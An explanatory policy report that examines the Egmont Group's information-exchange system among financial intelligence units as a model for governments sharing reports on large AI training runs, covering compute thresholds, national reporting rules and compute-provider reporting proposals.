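# The Egmont Group of financial intelligence units as a model for sharing reports on AI training runs

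## What are the Egmont Group and a training-run report?

The Egmont Group is an international network of more than 180 financial intelligence units (FIUs), the national agencies to which banks and other businesses report transactions that look like money laundering or terrorist financing. The units exchange information about suspects over the Group's secure network, under rules on how recipients may use the information. The Group is named after the Egmont Palace in Brussels, where the first units met in 1995.

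Governments have recently begun asking companies to report when they are training very large AI models. A developer may have its headquarters in one country and rent hardware in another, so the authorities that receive these reports may have reason to compare them. Agencies in the Egmont Group already do this with confidential reports from private firms. How well the Group serves as a model depends on what a financial intelligence unit (FIU) does, what holds the Group together, and what a training-run report would contain.

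### From a bank's suspicion to a prosecutor

An FIU receives reports from banks, analyses them and passes its findings to the police, a step the official texts call dissemination. The Egmont Group's *Annual Report 2024–2025* describes a case from India that includes all three steps. An online foreign-exchange broker, called M/s ABC in the report, took money from Indian customers without authorisation from any Indian financial regulator. Customers paid into the bank accounts of shell companies that posed as online shops. The shell companies then sent the money abroad, using fake invoices to present it as payment for services that nobody had supplied.

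A bank that handles such a payment sees only a part of the scheme, such as a customer whose identity papers look wrong or a remittance too large for the business. It then files a suspicious transaction report (STR), which banks and other obliged businesses must send to their FIU when they suspect laundering, a related crime or terrorist financing. In the Indian case, the grounds for the STRs included cryptocurrency transactions, identity anomalies, cyber crime complaints and high-value remittances. India's unit, FIU-IND, analysed the STRs with software that clusters related transactions and traces funds, and found that the broker was a main beneficiary. It sent its analysis to the Directorate of Enforcement, the agency that investigates laundering in India. The Directorate's investigators went through the statements of about 1,000 accounts, while seven foreign FIUs answered FIU-IND's requests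 and helped to trace the people behind the firm. The authorities attached assets worth about $194 million, including 19 properties overseas, and the Directorate filed a prosecution complaint that a special court has taken up.

FIU-IND provided a lead without accusing anyone, and another agency had to turn that lead into evidence. The case was a finalist for the Group's annual prize, so it illustrates how the process is meant to work but doesn't indicate how often an STR gets that far.

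Many reports are threshold reports, which a business files whenever a transaction passes a fixed size, whether or not it suspects the customer. These often become useful years later, once investigators know whose reports to look up. In March 2024 Philippine police raided a compound that housed an investment-scam operation and freed 630 people, and suspicion then fell on the town's mayor. The Philippine unit, the Anti-Money Laundering Council, went back through threshold reports on her that began in 2006. They recorded about two billion pesos in cash and cheque deposits, which surged after the companies at the compound started up. Together with suspicious transaction reports (STRs) and bank documents, they supported a complaint on which the justice department approved 62 counts of laundering against the mayor and 31 others.

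Threshold reports also make up most of the volume. For 2024, the Egmont Group counted 852 million threshold reports among its members, nearly 38 times the 22.6 million STRs and similar reports. It counted another 305 million reports on large cash transactions separately. These totals depend on national law and on how many units answer the survey.

### The standard behind the units

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards and has countries assessed against them, requires countries to have an FIU. FATF (2012) adopted its current Recommendations in February 2012 and last updated them in June 2026. The Egmont Group (2025) takes the definition of an FIU in its charter from Recommendation 29. Under that recommendation, a country should have a national centre that receives and analyses STRs and other information relevant to money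 laundering, terrorist financing and the "predicate offences" that produce the laundered money, and that disseminates the results. The centre should be able to get more information from the reporting business, and it should have timely access to financial, administrative and law enforcement information.

FATF's interpretive note, which the charter reprints, distinguishes operational analysis, which follows particular people and assets, from strategic analysis, which looks for trends. Under the note, the FIU has the final decision on dissemination, so when the police ask for information, it decides whether to analyse the matter and whether to hand anything over. Countries have set up quite different kinds of FIU within this outline. Of the 139 units that answered the Egmont Group's 2025 survey, 102 were administrative agencies, 18 were law enforcement bodies, 2 were judicial and 17 were hybrids.

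Recommendation 40 covers cooperation between such agencies across borders. CFATF, FATF's Caribbean sister body, publishes a copy, *Recommendation 40*, that predates the June 2026 update. Under that version, authorities should provide the widest range of cooperation, both on request and unprompted, and countries should give them a lawful basis for it. An agency should not refuse a request because it also touches on tax, because the law binds banks to secrecy, or because the foreign counterpart is a police body and not a ministry. Nor should it refuse because an inquiry is under way at home, unless the help would impede that inquiry. It may refuse if the other side cannot protect the information. FIUs should have the power to exchange everything that Recommendation 29 lets them obtain and, on a reciprocal basis, anything else they can obtain at home. The recipient may use the information only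 for the agreed purpose, unless the provider consents beforehand to another use.

FATF has no court to enforce this, so it relies on mutual evaluations, in which assessors from other countries examine a country's laws and how well they work, and on two public lists. FATF's *grey list* (2026) names countries that have committed to fix strategic deficiencies within agreed timeframes and that FATF monitors more closely while they do so. The black list names high-risk jurisdictions that FATF calls on other countries to act against. According to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the June 2026 meeting, FATF adopted evaluations of Canada and Türkiye, added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina to the grey list, removed Namibia and Algeria from it, and kept Iran on the black list. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reported that in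 October FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the grey list after visits to each. A government with a weak FIU therefore faces pressure from FATF, but the Egmont Group has no comparable power over governments.

### How the Egmont Group works

On 9 June 1995 a group of agencies, 13 by the Egmont Group's own history, met in Brussels and set up an informal forum. They were then called "financial disclosure units", according to *The Egmont Group of Financial Intelligence Units* by FinCEN, the American FIU. They had a secure network by 1997 and a coordinating committee by 2002, but no charter or permanent Secretariat until 2007, when the Secretariat was set up in Canada. Membership stood at 182 in the 2024–2025 report. In July 2026 the units of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eswatini, Madagascar and Rwanda joined, bringing the total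 to 186, according to the Egmont Group's *2026 Egmont Plenary, Baku, Azerbaijan Co-Chairs’ Statement* (2026).

The members' directors, sitting together as the Heads of FIU, govern the Group. Under the Egmont Group's charter they admit members, suspend or expel them, approve the budget, amend the charter itself, and keep every management power that they have not explicitly delegated. They meet at least once a year. Between meetings the work falls to others:

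- The Chair, whom the Heads choose for two years with an option of two more, leads the Group and speaks for it. Elżbieta Franków-Jaśkiewicz of the Polish unit won a further term in July 2026.
- The Egmont Committee brings together the Chair, the Vice Chairs, the heads of the four working groups, the representatives of the eight regions, the representative for the secure network and the Executive Secretary. It coordinates and recommends, and decides only what the Heads have delegated to it.
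- The Secretariat, under the Executive Secretary, runs the office and the daily operation of the secure network.

Every member pays towards this, on a formula that weighs its country's GDP and GDP per head.

The Heads decide by consensus, which does not require unanimity. The charter defines it as general agreement after "due consideration" of any formal and substantiated objection. Under a footnote, the Chair decides whether an objection is substantiated. If it is, the members must resolve or address it, and the Chair also judges whether they have done so. Once the Chair thinks they have, the objecting member can no longer block the decision. This stops one agency from holding up a body of 186, but it makes much depend on the Chair's judgement. The Heads can hear appeals against the Chair's decisions, though they decide those by consensus too. The footnote covers only a "single member",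 and the charter sets no majority for cases where a sizeable minority keeps objecting.

The charter states at the outset that it is binding, and serious breaches lead to the Group's Support and Compliance Process, which can end in suspension. But it is an agreement between agencies, not a treaty. The agencies' directors approved the text and can amend it without asking a parliament. The charter does not oblige states to change their laws. A unit must already have the "legal capability" to exchange information before it joins, and according to the charter, legal restrictions still hinder exchange between some members. For this reason, units continue to sign bilateral memoranda of understanding, with 47 signed at the 2025 plenary and 33 at the next.

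The Egmont Group's members are agencies rather than states, which has a diplomatic advantage. Its 2025 list includes units from Taiwan, Kosovo and Palestine, whose statehood many governments dispute, and from Hong Kong, Macao, Jersey and Guernsey, which are not states. A treaty among states would have had to settle awkward questions about their status before admitting them all. The list includes no unit from mainland China.

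### Training runs and the reports about them

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The developer feeds data through the model and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations, in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). A chip's speed, by contrast, is measured in operations per second. A compute threshold is a total number of operations above which a legal duty applies. Legislators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. But it is a crude proxy for danger, since better methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations.

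A training-run report is a notice to a public authority that a training run above a set size is planned, under way or finished. Some developers own their data centers, and others rent from a compute provider, a company that rents out or operates the hardware on which others train. Either the developer or the provider might file the report. The authority that receives it is called a compute regulator here, whatever its official title.

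Take an invented example, with the threshold at 10^26 operations, a figure that legislators have used. A provider reports that a customer (legal name, country of registration, ultimate owner) has rented 20,000 chips of a stated model at a stated site from 1 March for 90 days. Each chip can perform 2 × 10^15 operations per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the hardware could perform at most

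20,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

No run keeps its chips at full speed throughout. If the customer achieves 40 per cent of the maximum, the true total is about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, still slightly above the threshold. The provider knows the chips, the dates and who is paying, but can only estimate the total. The developer knows the total and whether this was one run or several small ones. Honest reports from the two on the same run could therefore give totals that differ by a factor of two or three.

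FIUs would call this a threshold report. It implies no wrongdoing, and most reports would describe the ordinary business of large companies. Unlike a bank transfer, which takes a moment and leaves a record at both ends, a training run lasts for months, so a regulator that learns of it early enough could ask questions before the model exists.

### Linking and pooling

Two countries that hold such reports can share them by linking their databases or by pooling the reports. If they link their databases, each country keeps its own records under its own law. When one has a question, it asks the other, which searches its records, decides what it may release, and replies. If they pool the reports, they put them in one database that either country can search or use to calculate totals.

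The Egmont Group links financial intelligence units through a network they own in common, but each unit keeps its own suspicious transaction reports (STRs). In 2024 the units sent each other 22,625 requests, by the Egmont Group's count, or roughly one for every thousand STRs and similar reports they received. Some requests covered more than fifty people or companies, so the ratio understates the traffic, but most reports clearly never come up in a foreign unit's enquiry. Requests are enough for an investigation like the Indian one, because FIU-IND had a name and knew what it wanted to ask.

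Exchange by request works badly when no unit has a name to ask about. Suppose a launderer keeps accounts in four countries and does something slightly odd in each. Four financial intelligence units (FIUs) then hold one weak report apiece, and none has grounds to write to the others. A pooled database would hold all four reports together. Participants at an October 2026 summit of the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime (GCFFC), an alliance of public bodies, banks and campaigners, complained that FIUs receive reports "they cannot match across borders", in the words of GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026). This is opinion rather than measurement, but the Egmont Group seems to be responding to the same problem. It is developing a system in which software checks whether two units both hold records on the same person or company. Its next strategic plan could go further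 and mandate more systematic exchange, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Egmont Group looks ahead to more systematic information exchange* (2026).

Matching still requires a name that appears in both countries' reports. A pool can also be used to total quantities across all the countries, such as how much money one group of companies has moved or how much computing it has done. But countries that pool their reports lose some control over them, because other governments can search the common store without asking and a single breach exposes everyone's reports. If countries link their databases instead, each can refuse a request, and a breach of one database exposes only that country's reports.

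## Which governments collect reports on AI training runs, and who holds them?

Few governments collect reports on training runs. The European Union requires developers to notify it when a model's training passes a set size, often before the training is finished. The United States imposed a similar requirement in 2023 and dropped it in January 2025. California, New York and South Korea use a compute threshold to decide which developers to regulate, but the reports those developers file deal mainly with incidents and risk management. China's filings begin when a service opens to the public, and British law requires no reports. Developers file the reports in all these systems, and none requires a compute provider to tell the authorities that a customer is training a large model.

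### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and puts stricter duties on those with "systemic risk". A model falls into that class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the Act as it stood in July 2026, the law presumes a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the invented example above. The Commission, the EU's executive, must change the Act's threshold when technical progress makes it outdated.

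According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold, or after "it becomes known" that it will. (The Act calls the developer a "provider", which does not mean a compute provider.) The second trigger means that notice can be due before training ends. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that developers allocate their hardware in advance, so they should estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run begins and notify if the estimate is over the threshold. If it is under, they must keep monitoring their usage and notify once they learn that the model will cross the threshold after all. The guidelines are the Commission's reading of the Act and do not bind the courts.

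In the notice, the European Commission (2025) asks for the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and a description of how the developer calculated it. One accepted method is the calculation in the invented example, so the 20,000-chip run there would be reported as 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The guidelines allow an error of 30 per cent of the reported figure, so the true total could be anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^26. This hardly matters for the EU, because both figures are far above its threshold of 10^25. But a country with a threshold of 10^26 that received a copy of the notice could not tell from it whether the run was above that threshold.

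Differing definitions would also make totals harder to compare across borders. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including discarded samples. It excludes safety evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs the developer uses to train a smaller one. A small model trained this way can therefore stay below the threshold even if its parent is very large, although the parent would need its own notice if it went on the market. Another country could reasonably count differently, and a developer reporting accurately to both would then file two different numbers for the same model.

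The guidelines do not require the developer to report which country the run takes place in, who owns the chips or when the run will end. The description of the method may include some of this. The Commission can get more by requesting the technical documentation that developers must keep. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this documentation covers the training process, computational resources and energy consumption.

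Selling the model in the EU triggers the duty to notify. A Californian company that trains in Texas must notify the European Commission if it plans to offer the model in the EU, and a developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. A company that trained a model in a European data center but sold it only in Asia would not have to notify the Commission. Even a model kept in-house can require notice, because the Commission treats some internal use as placing the model on the market, for instance when the model is essential to a service that the company sells to others. But a purely experimental model could be very large and still require no notice.

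Developers file their notices with the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises models with systemic risk for all 27 member states. National authorities are not entitled to copies, but they can ask the AI Office to request a developer's documentation when they need it for their own work. The EU already pools these notices, because the law has developers send them all to the Commission. Member states gave up no notices of their own, because none had been collecting them. The public sees only a list of models with systemic risk, which the Commission must publish subject to the protection of trade secrets.

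Article 78 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* page, requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code, along with investigations and national security interests. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. That deletion rule would be hard to reconcile with a permanent international store of old reports. However, the Commission and member states may, where necessary, exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU under bilateral or multilateral arrangements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. A network of compute regulators would therefore have a legal basis on the European side, provided the EU accepted its confidentiality rules.

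For the first year, the duty to notify carried no penalty. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the AI Omnibus, the amending law that postponed the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, did not change these powers.

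Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can require access to a model's source code, its weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and the infrastructure that hosts it. The developer must provide this access even if someone else owns the infrastructure. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding of infringement. The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq reports that one set of requests dealt with safety, security and outside evaluation, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries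 of their training data. Neither set seems to have been about the size of training runs.

If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the company, but it first has to find out. A scientific panel can alert it, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with developers. Hardware owners do not routinely file a second report that the AI Office could use to check a developer's figure.

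### The United States

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required reports on both AI models and computing clusters. A company that was developing, or intended to develop, a model using more than 10^26 operations had to report its training activities, the security around them, who held the model weights, and the results of adversarial safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, which would take 50,000 of the chips in the invented example. Compute providers that owned such clusters had to report them, but these reports did not have to cover what customers were doing with the machines.

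President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the president survey industry for national defence. The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey, and in September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. Companies would have notified the Bureau every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer the Bureau's questions. The statute keeps survey answers confidential unless the president, or an official acting for him, decides that withholding them would harm the national defence. The proposed rule was meant to inform the American government about its own industrial base, and it included no arrangement for sharing reports with foreign regulators.

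A second proposal, from January 2024, is the closest any of these governments has come to making compute providers report training runs. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, and to report to the Commerce Department when they knew one was training a large model that could aid cyberattacks. The report would have named the customer and included details such as the run's estimated compute and expected start and end dates. The rule would not have required reports on American customers.

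President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before either proposal had become a final rule. The revocation ended the obligation to report a training run to the federal government because of its size. It did not repeal the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order the survey again, as long as Congress keeps the statute in force. The customer-identification part of the cloud proposal also rests on an order from January 2021, which remained in force.

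The Biden administration had also tried to get reports from hardware owners through its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which capped exports of advanced chips to most countries. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the caps could rise if providers met security standards and accepted stringent reporting rules. Foreign data center operators would thus have filed reports in return for more chips. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind this rule too.

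California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. This includes developers whose training run has only just started, but the law doesn't require them to report the run. They must publish a description of each new model when they release it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also send the Office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could reveal that a large unreleased model exists, which the EU's notice might miss. The incident reports and summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The state may share them with its legislature, governor and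 agencies and with the federal government, but the law doesn't list any foreign authority as a recipient.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold. Large developers must register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. They must also report safety incidents within 72 hours, but the state will not have a list of their training runs.

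### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its decree sets extra safety duties for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry therefore learns that a model of that size exists, but the submission covers risk management, and the Act does not tie it to the start of a training run.

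China has no compute threshold for reporting. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which publishes lists of the services it has registered. Models developed for research and not offered to the public fall outside the rules for generative services, so a Chinese developer could spend months on a very large run before any of these rules applied. In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, but no statute requires them to report training runs to it.

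| Jurisdiction | Threshold | Who files | What the authority receives | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10^25 operations | Developer | Estimated compute and method, within two weeks of knowing | European Commission (AI Office) |
| United States, 2023 to January 2025 | 10^26 operations; clusters of 10^20 operations per second | Developer; cluster owner | Training activities, security, test results; location and power of clusters | Commerce Department |
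| California | 10^26 operations | Developer | Incidents; summaries of internal-use risk from the largest firms | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from 2027 | 10^26 operations | Developer | Registration; incidents | Department of Financial Services |
| South Korea | 10^26 operations | Developer | Results of risk management | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| China | None; public release triggers the duty | Company offering the service | Algorithm details and security assessment | Cyberspace Administration |
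| United Kingdom | None | Nobody | Nothing by law | None |

These holders are very different kinds of body, and some of them may lack the independence that a network would want from its members.

### Proposals to make compute providers report

Banks file suspicious transaction reports (STRs) on their customers, who are not supposed to know. Under every rule in force today that requires reports on training runs, AI companies report on their own conduct. Several researchers have proposed that compute providers report on their customers, as banks do.

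Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, borrow the idea from finance, where "know your customer" means that a bank must establish who it is dealing with. They ask the American government to set a compute threshold and adjust it over time so that it covers only the most advanced AI development. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report "high-risk entities" to the government. These reports would resemble suspicious transaction reports more than threshold reports, because the provider would have to judge which customers are high-risk. Egan and Heim also want the government to build the scheme with the cloud industry and to promote matching rules abroad, since customers could otherwise avoid the checks by renting compute in another country.

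Heim, Egan and others argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that a provider can estimate how much compute a job has used, much as in the invented example. It can also often tell whether the job is a large training run or the everyday running of a finished model, because the two use the hardware differently. Neither requires reading the customer's data or code, and the provider already has most of the information it needs. In their scheme, the provider would keep records for governments, check customers' claims about their work, and in some cases enforce the rules, for example by refusing service.

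California's bill SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who rented enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, and to assess whether the customer meant to do so. The operators would have kept the records for seven years and shown them to the state's attorney general only on request.

All of these schemes face serious objections. Providers are uncertain about the total, and the signs that distinguish training from other work are imperfect, especially if the customer tries to disguise them. Under a crude rule, a company that rents 20,000 chips to answer users' questions would look like one training a large model. If providers reported every such customer, the regulator would learn a good deal about ordinary businesses and their commercial plans. But providers that had to report only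 what they knew to be training would have a reason not to look too closely. A customer can also split a run among several providers so that none sees the full amount. Cloud companies worry, too, that customers who value secrecy will move to a competitor in a country without the rule.

Perhaps the most awkward objection to provider reports is that some of the largest developers don't rent computing power. xAI trained Grok-3 in its own data center in Memphis, and Google trains on its own chips. In these cases the compute provider and the developer are the same company, so a second report from it would confirm very little. Provider reports would be most useful for smaller or less established developers and for foreign customers of American clouds, the group that the January 2024 proposal singled out.

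### How many reports would there be?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train. The newest date from mid-2025, so the total is certainly higher now. Another 22 models were probably below 10^25, but Epoch could not rule them out. Only two of the 33 have an estimate above 10^26. Epoch puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, which it rates as a high-precision figure, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, which it calls speculative. For eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch gives no number and infers from their performance and their developers' resources that they must be over 10^25.

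This uncertainty is a reason to collect official reports. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. In tests on models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, whereas a developer's own notice to the Commission should be accurate to within 30 per cent. Epoch also cannot count models that nobody has announced.

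Few companies would file reports, because the 33 models come from only 12 developers. American developers trained 26 of the models, Chinese developers four, French developers two and a Saudi developer one. About four-fifths of the known runs of this size were therefore done by American companies, whose own government no longer requires reports on them. If the developers have complied, the Commission may well hold better official records of recent American training runs than the US government does.

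The number of models above each threshold is growing, though how fast depends on the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Both forecasts extrapolate current trends. Growth from Epoch's count of 33 models above 10^25 to the top of the first range would still mean fewer than 80 new models a year. FIUs together receive about that many STRs and similar reports every two minutes. Even with two reports on each model, one from the developer and one from the compute provider, a small staff could read them all.

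## How do the units exchange information over the Egmont Secure Web?

A financial intelligence unit (FIU) can request information from another unit over the Egmont Secure Web (ESW), a protected network for members. Staff at the other unit search their records and write back. A unit can also send information that the recipient did not ask for, which is called a spontaneous disclosure. The rules for both are in the Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025). The Heads of FIU first approved the Principles in 2013 and last revised them in July 2025. Like the charter, the Principles are binding, but several of the duties are loosely worded.

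### One request from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, the Polish unit is analysing a suspicious transaction report (STR) on a car dealer in Warsaw. Over eighteen months the dealer has sent €2 million to a company with a bank account in Cyprus. Polish records don't show who owns the company, so a Polish analyst writes to the Cypriot unit.

Her request has to describe the case, explain the link with Cyprus and give the reason for asking. As far as possible, it should also state how the Polish unit will use the answer, so that the Cypriot unit can lawfully release the information. If she is asking on behalf of the Polish police, she has to say so. Under the 2025 revision of the Principles, requests should also be "well-defined and specific" and no wider than the case needs. She can ask who owns the company and what happened to the €2 million, but she shouldn't ask for everything the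 Cypriots hold on companies with Polish customers. If she wants ten years of account records, she has to explain why they matter.

The Cypriot unit should acknowledge the request and then search at home as if the case were its own. It can look through the reports it has received, administrative and police records, and public sources, and it should be able to ask the bank for more. In principle the Polish analyst gets whatever a Cypriot analyst could have found. But the Principles make such searches "subject to any limitations or restrictions imposed by either FIU", without listing which limitations are acceptable. They rule out "unreasonable or unduly restrictive conditions" but leave the two units to settle what is reasonable. How much a foreign unit receives depends a good deal on the law of the country it asks, because a unit that cannot demand bank records for its own cases can't get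 them for Poland either.

The Principles encourage the Cypriot unit to send at least an interim, partial or negative answer within 30 business days, or about six weeks. Because the Principles only encourage this, a unit that takes three months has missed the target but has not clearly broken a rule. A note saying that the search is continuing would meet the target, and the full reply has no deadline beyond the general duty to answer "in a timely manner".

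Six weeks is too long if the company is about to move the money on. The analyst can mark the request as urgent and explain why, and the Cypriot unit should then do its best to meet her deadline. Members should also be able to quickly exchange the information needed to suspend a transaction. Units differ in their powers to stop a payment. Of the 139 units that answered the Egmont Group's 2025 survey, 97 could postpone or suspend transactions and 58 could freeze assets. A footnote to the Principles advises members to look up a counterpart's powers in the Group's census before they ask.

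The Cypriot unit may refuse the request, but it must justify the refusal. In addition to the grounds for refusal in FATF's Recommendation 40, the Principles let a unit refuse a counterpart that does not reciprocate or has repeatedly cooperated badly. This may be the system's most practical incentive to cooperate, because a unit that neglects others' requests can expect them to neglect its own. If the Cypriot unit replies, it states how the Polish unit may use the information, and any further use needs the Cypriot unit's consent. If asked, the Polish unit should, whenever possible, tell the Cypriot unit how it used the information and what its analysis found.

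### Mass requests and spontaneous disclosures

The Principles discourage a unit from asking every member at once, even when it does not know which countries a suspect has used. A unit that writes to several others simultaneously must explain what links the case to those countries, and it should not use a large distribution list unless it can justify the link to every recipient. The rule exists because a mass request takes the sender almost no time and the recipients a great deal. If one request went to all 185 other members and each spent two hours searching, the network would use 370 hours of staff time, mostly on searches that found nothing. The drawback is that a unit with a real suspicion but no idea which countries are involved has no proper way of asking.

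Spontaneous disclosures fill part of this gap, because the unit that holds the information takes the first step. Suppose the Cypriot unit receives an STR on the same company and sees that the money comes from Warsaw. It can tell the Polish unit without waiting for a request that may never come. The 2025 revision added a separate principle that encourages members to send these disclosures. The recipient need not respond, but if a disclosure leads to a successful investigation or prosecution, it should "strive" to tell the sender how useful the information was.

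Units send far more disclosures than requests. The Egmont Group counted 106,736 disclosures in 2024, between four and five for every request. That figure includes disclosures to foreign authorities other than FIUs, so the traffic between units is somewhat smaller. EU law probably accounts for many of the disclosures. Under the EU's Fourth Anti-Money Laundering Directive of 2015, an FIU that receives a report concerning another member state has to forward it promptly. The report may be an STR about a customer who lives across the border, forwarded without any analysis. The number of disclosures is therefore a poor measure of how many useful tips the units give one another.

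### The network that FinCEN ran

The ESW opened in 1997, and for years FinCEN, the American FIU, ran it on behalf of the other members. FinCEN's *Egmont Secure Website (ESW) Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)* (2016) describes a system with two services, secure email between units and a website where members could read reference documents. FinCEN described the system as only a "transmission medium".

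When an analyst sent a message, the system encrypted it and held it until the addressee collected it, a few minutes to a few days later. To open it, the addressee needed a private key, a secret code belonging to that account holder. Nobody could search stored messages. Apart from disaster-recovery backups, then, the network kept no central archive of requests and replies, and any lasting record was in the two units' files.

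FinCEN stated that it did not monitor the content of messages between authorised users. It did monitor the system's security to catch intruders, and it would refer evidence of misuse to the Egmont Committee for sanctions. The system also recorded login attempts, the access each user received, and the time and length of each connection, and FinCEN's administrators could see every user's profile. An operator with this information can learn something about other members without reading their messages, for instance that one unit has suddenly become very busy.

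The Secretariat, not FinCEN, granted accounts at the request of a unit's head, but only after the Heads of FIU had admitted the unit to the Group. FinCEN employees designed and developed the system to US federal security standards, and contractors staffed the help desk under non-disclosure agreements.

FinCEN wrote this assessment of its own system, so it is evidence of how the network was supposed to work, not an independent check. The other members had to trust a US Treasury agency with the channel they used to discuss cases and rely on it to keep the service running. FinCEN had some reason to keep them happy, because the Treasury counted users' satisfaction with the ESW towards one of FinCEN's performance measures.

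### The network that the Group runs itself

On 5 July 2023 the Heads of FIU, meeting in Abu Dhabi, approved the move to a new ESW, which the Egmont Group (2023) called a "modern, collaborative IT infrastructure". In the Egmont Group's *2022/2023 Annual Report* (2024), the interim Chair thanked FinCEN, the US unit, for its support with the design and implementation of the new system, which replaced FinCEN's own. The Group now manages the network itself.

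The Heads approved a new governance model for the new network at the Abu Dhabi meeting and temporarily appointed Hennie Verbeek-Kusters, the head of the Dutch unit, to represent the network on the Egmont Committee. At meetings in Malta in early 2024 they chose a board to set the direction of the Group's IT, according to the Egmont Group's *Annual Report 2023/2024*. Members from the units of El Salvador, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia joined the board in July 2025. The Heads still set the network's mandate and approve its major policies, but the board, whose members come from several continents, now makes decisions that FinCEN, the American unit, once largely made. This is fairer, but a board that meets only a few times a year may find it harder to run a secure computer system than FinCEN did.

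The Group has described the new network in more general terms than FinCEN used for the old one, mainly as secure, "future-proof" and equally accessible to every unit. Besides email, it has recordings of training sessions and a shared library, and in July 2025 the Heads endorsed improvements that would support analysis across several jurisdictions. The units therefore keep some shared material on the network, but not their STRs. The Group controls access and can cut a member off, as AMLP Forum's *Egmont Group issues statement on FIU Colombia* reports it did with Colombia's unit.

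Members do not have to use the ESW for every exchange. The Principles allow other networks that are at least as secure, reliable and effective, and some groups of units have their own. The members of a task force of units around Lake Chad and in the Sahel, which works on terrorist financing with the Group's support, all signed a single memorandum and launched an information-sharing platform. The most developed alternative is FIU.net, which the EU's FIUs use among themselves and which the Principles cite as an example.

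### Matching records without handing them over

Unlike the old ESW, FIU.net can match two units' records automatically. The 2015 directive requires units to forward cross-border reports and to use technology that lets them match their data anonymously. FIU.net's matching method is called Ma3tch.

In this kind of matching, each unit puts the names in its records into a standard form and runs them through a hash function, which turns each name into a code. The same name always produces the same code, but nobody can run the calculation backwards to recover the name. The unit sends its codes to the other units and keeps the names to itself. Each recipient does the same calculation on its own names and looks for codes that match. A match suggests that both units may have records on the same person, and the recipient can then write an ordinary request about that person.

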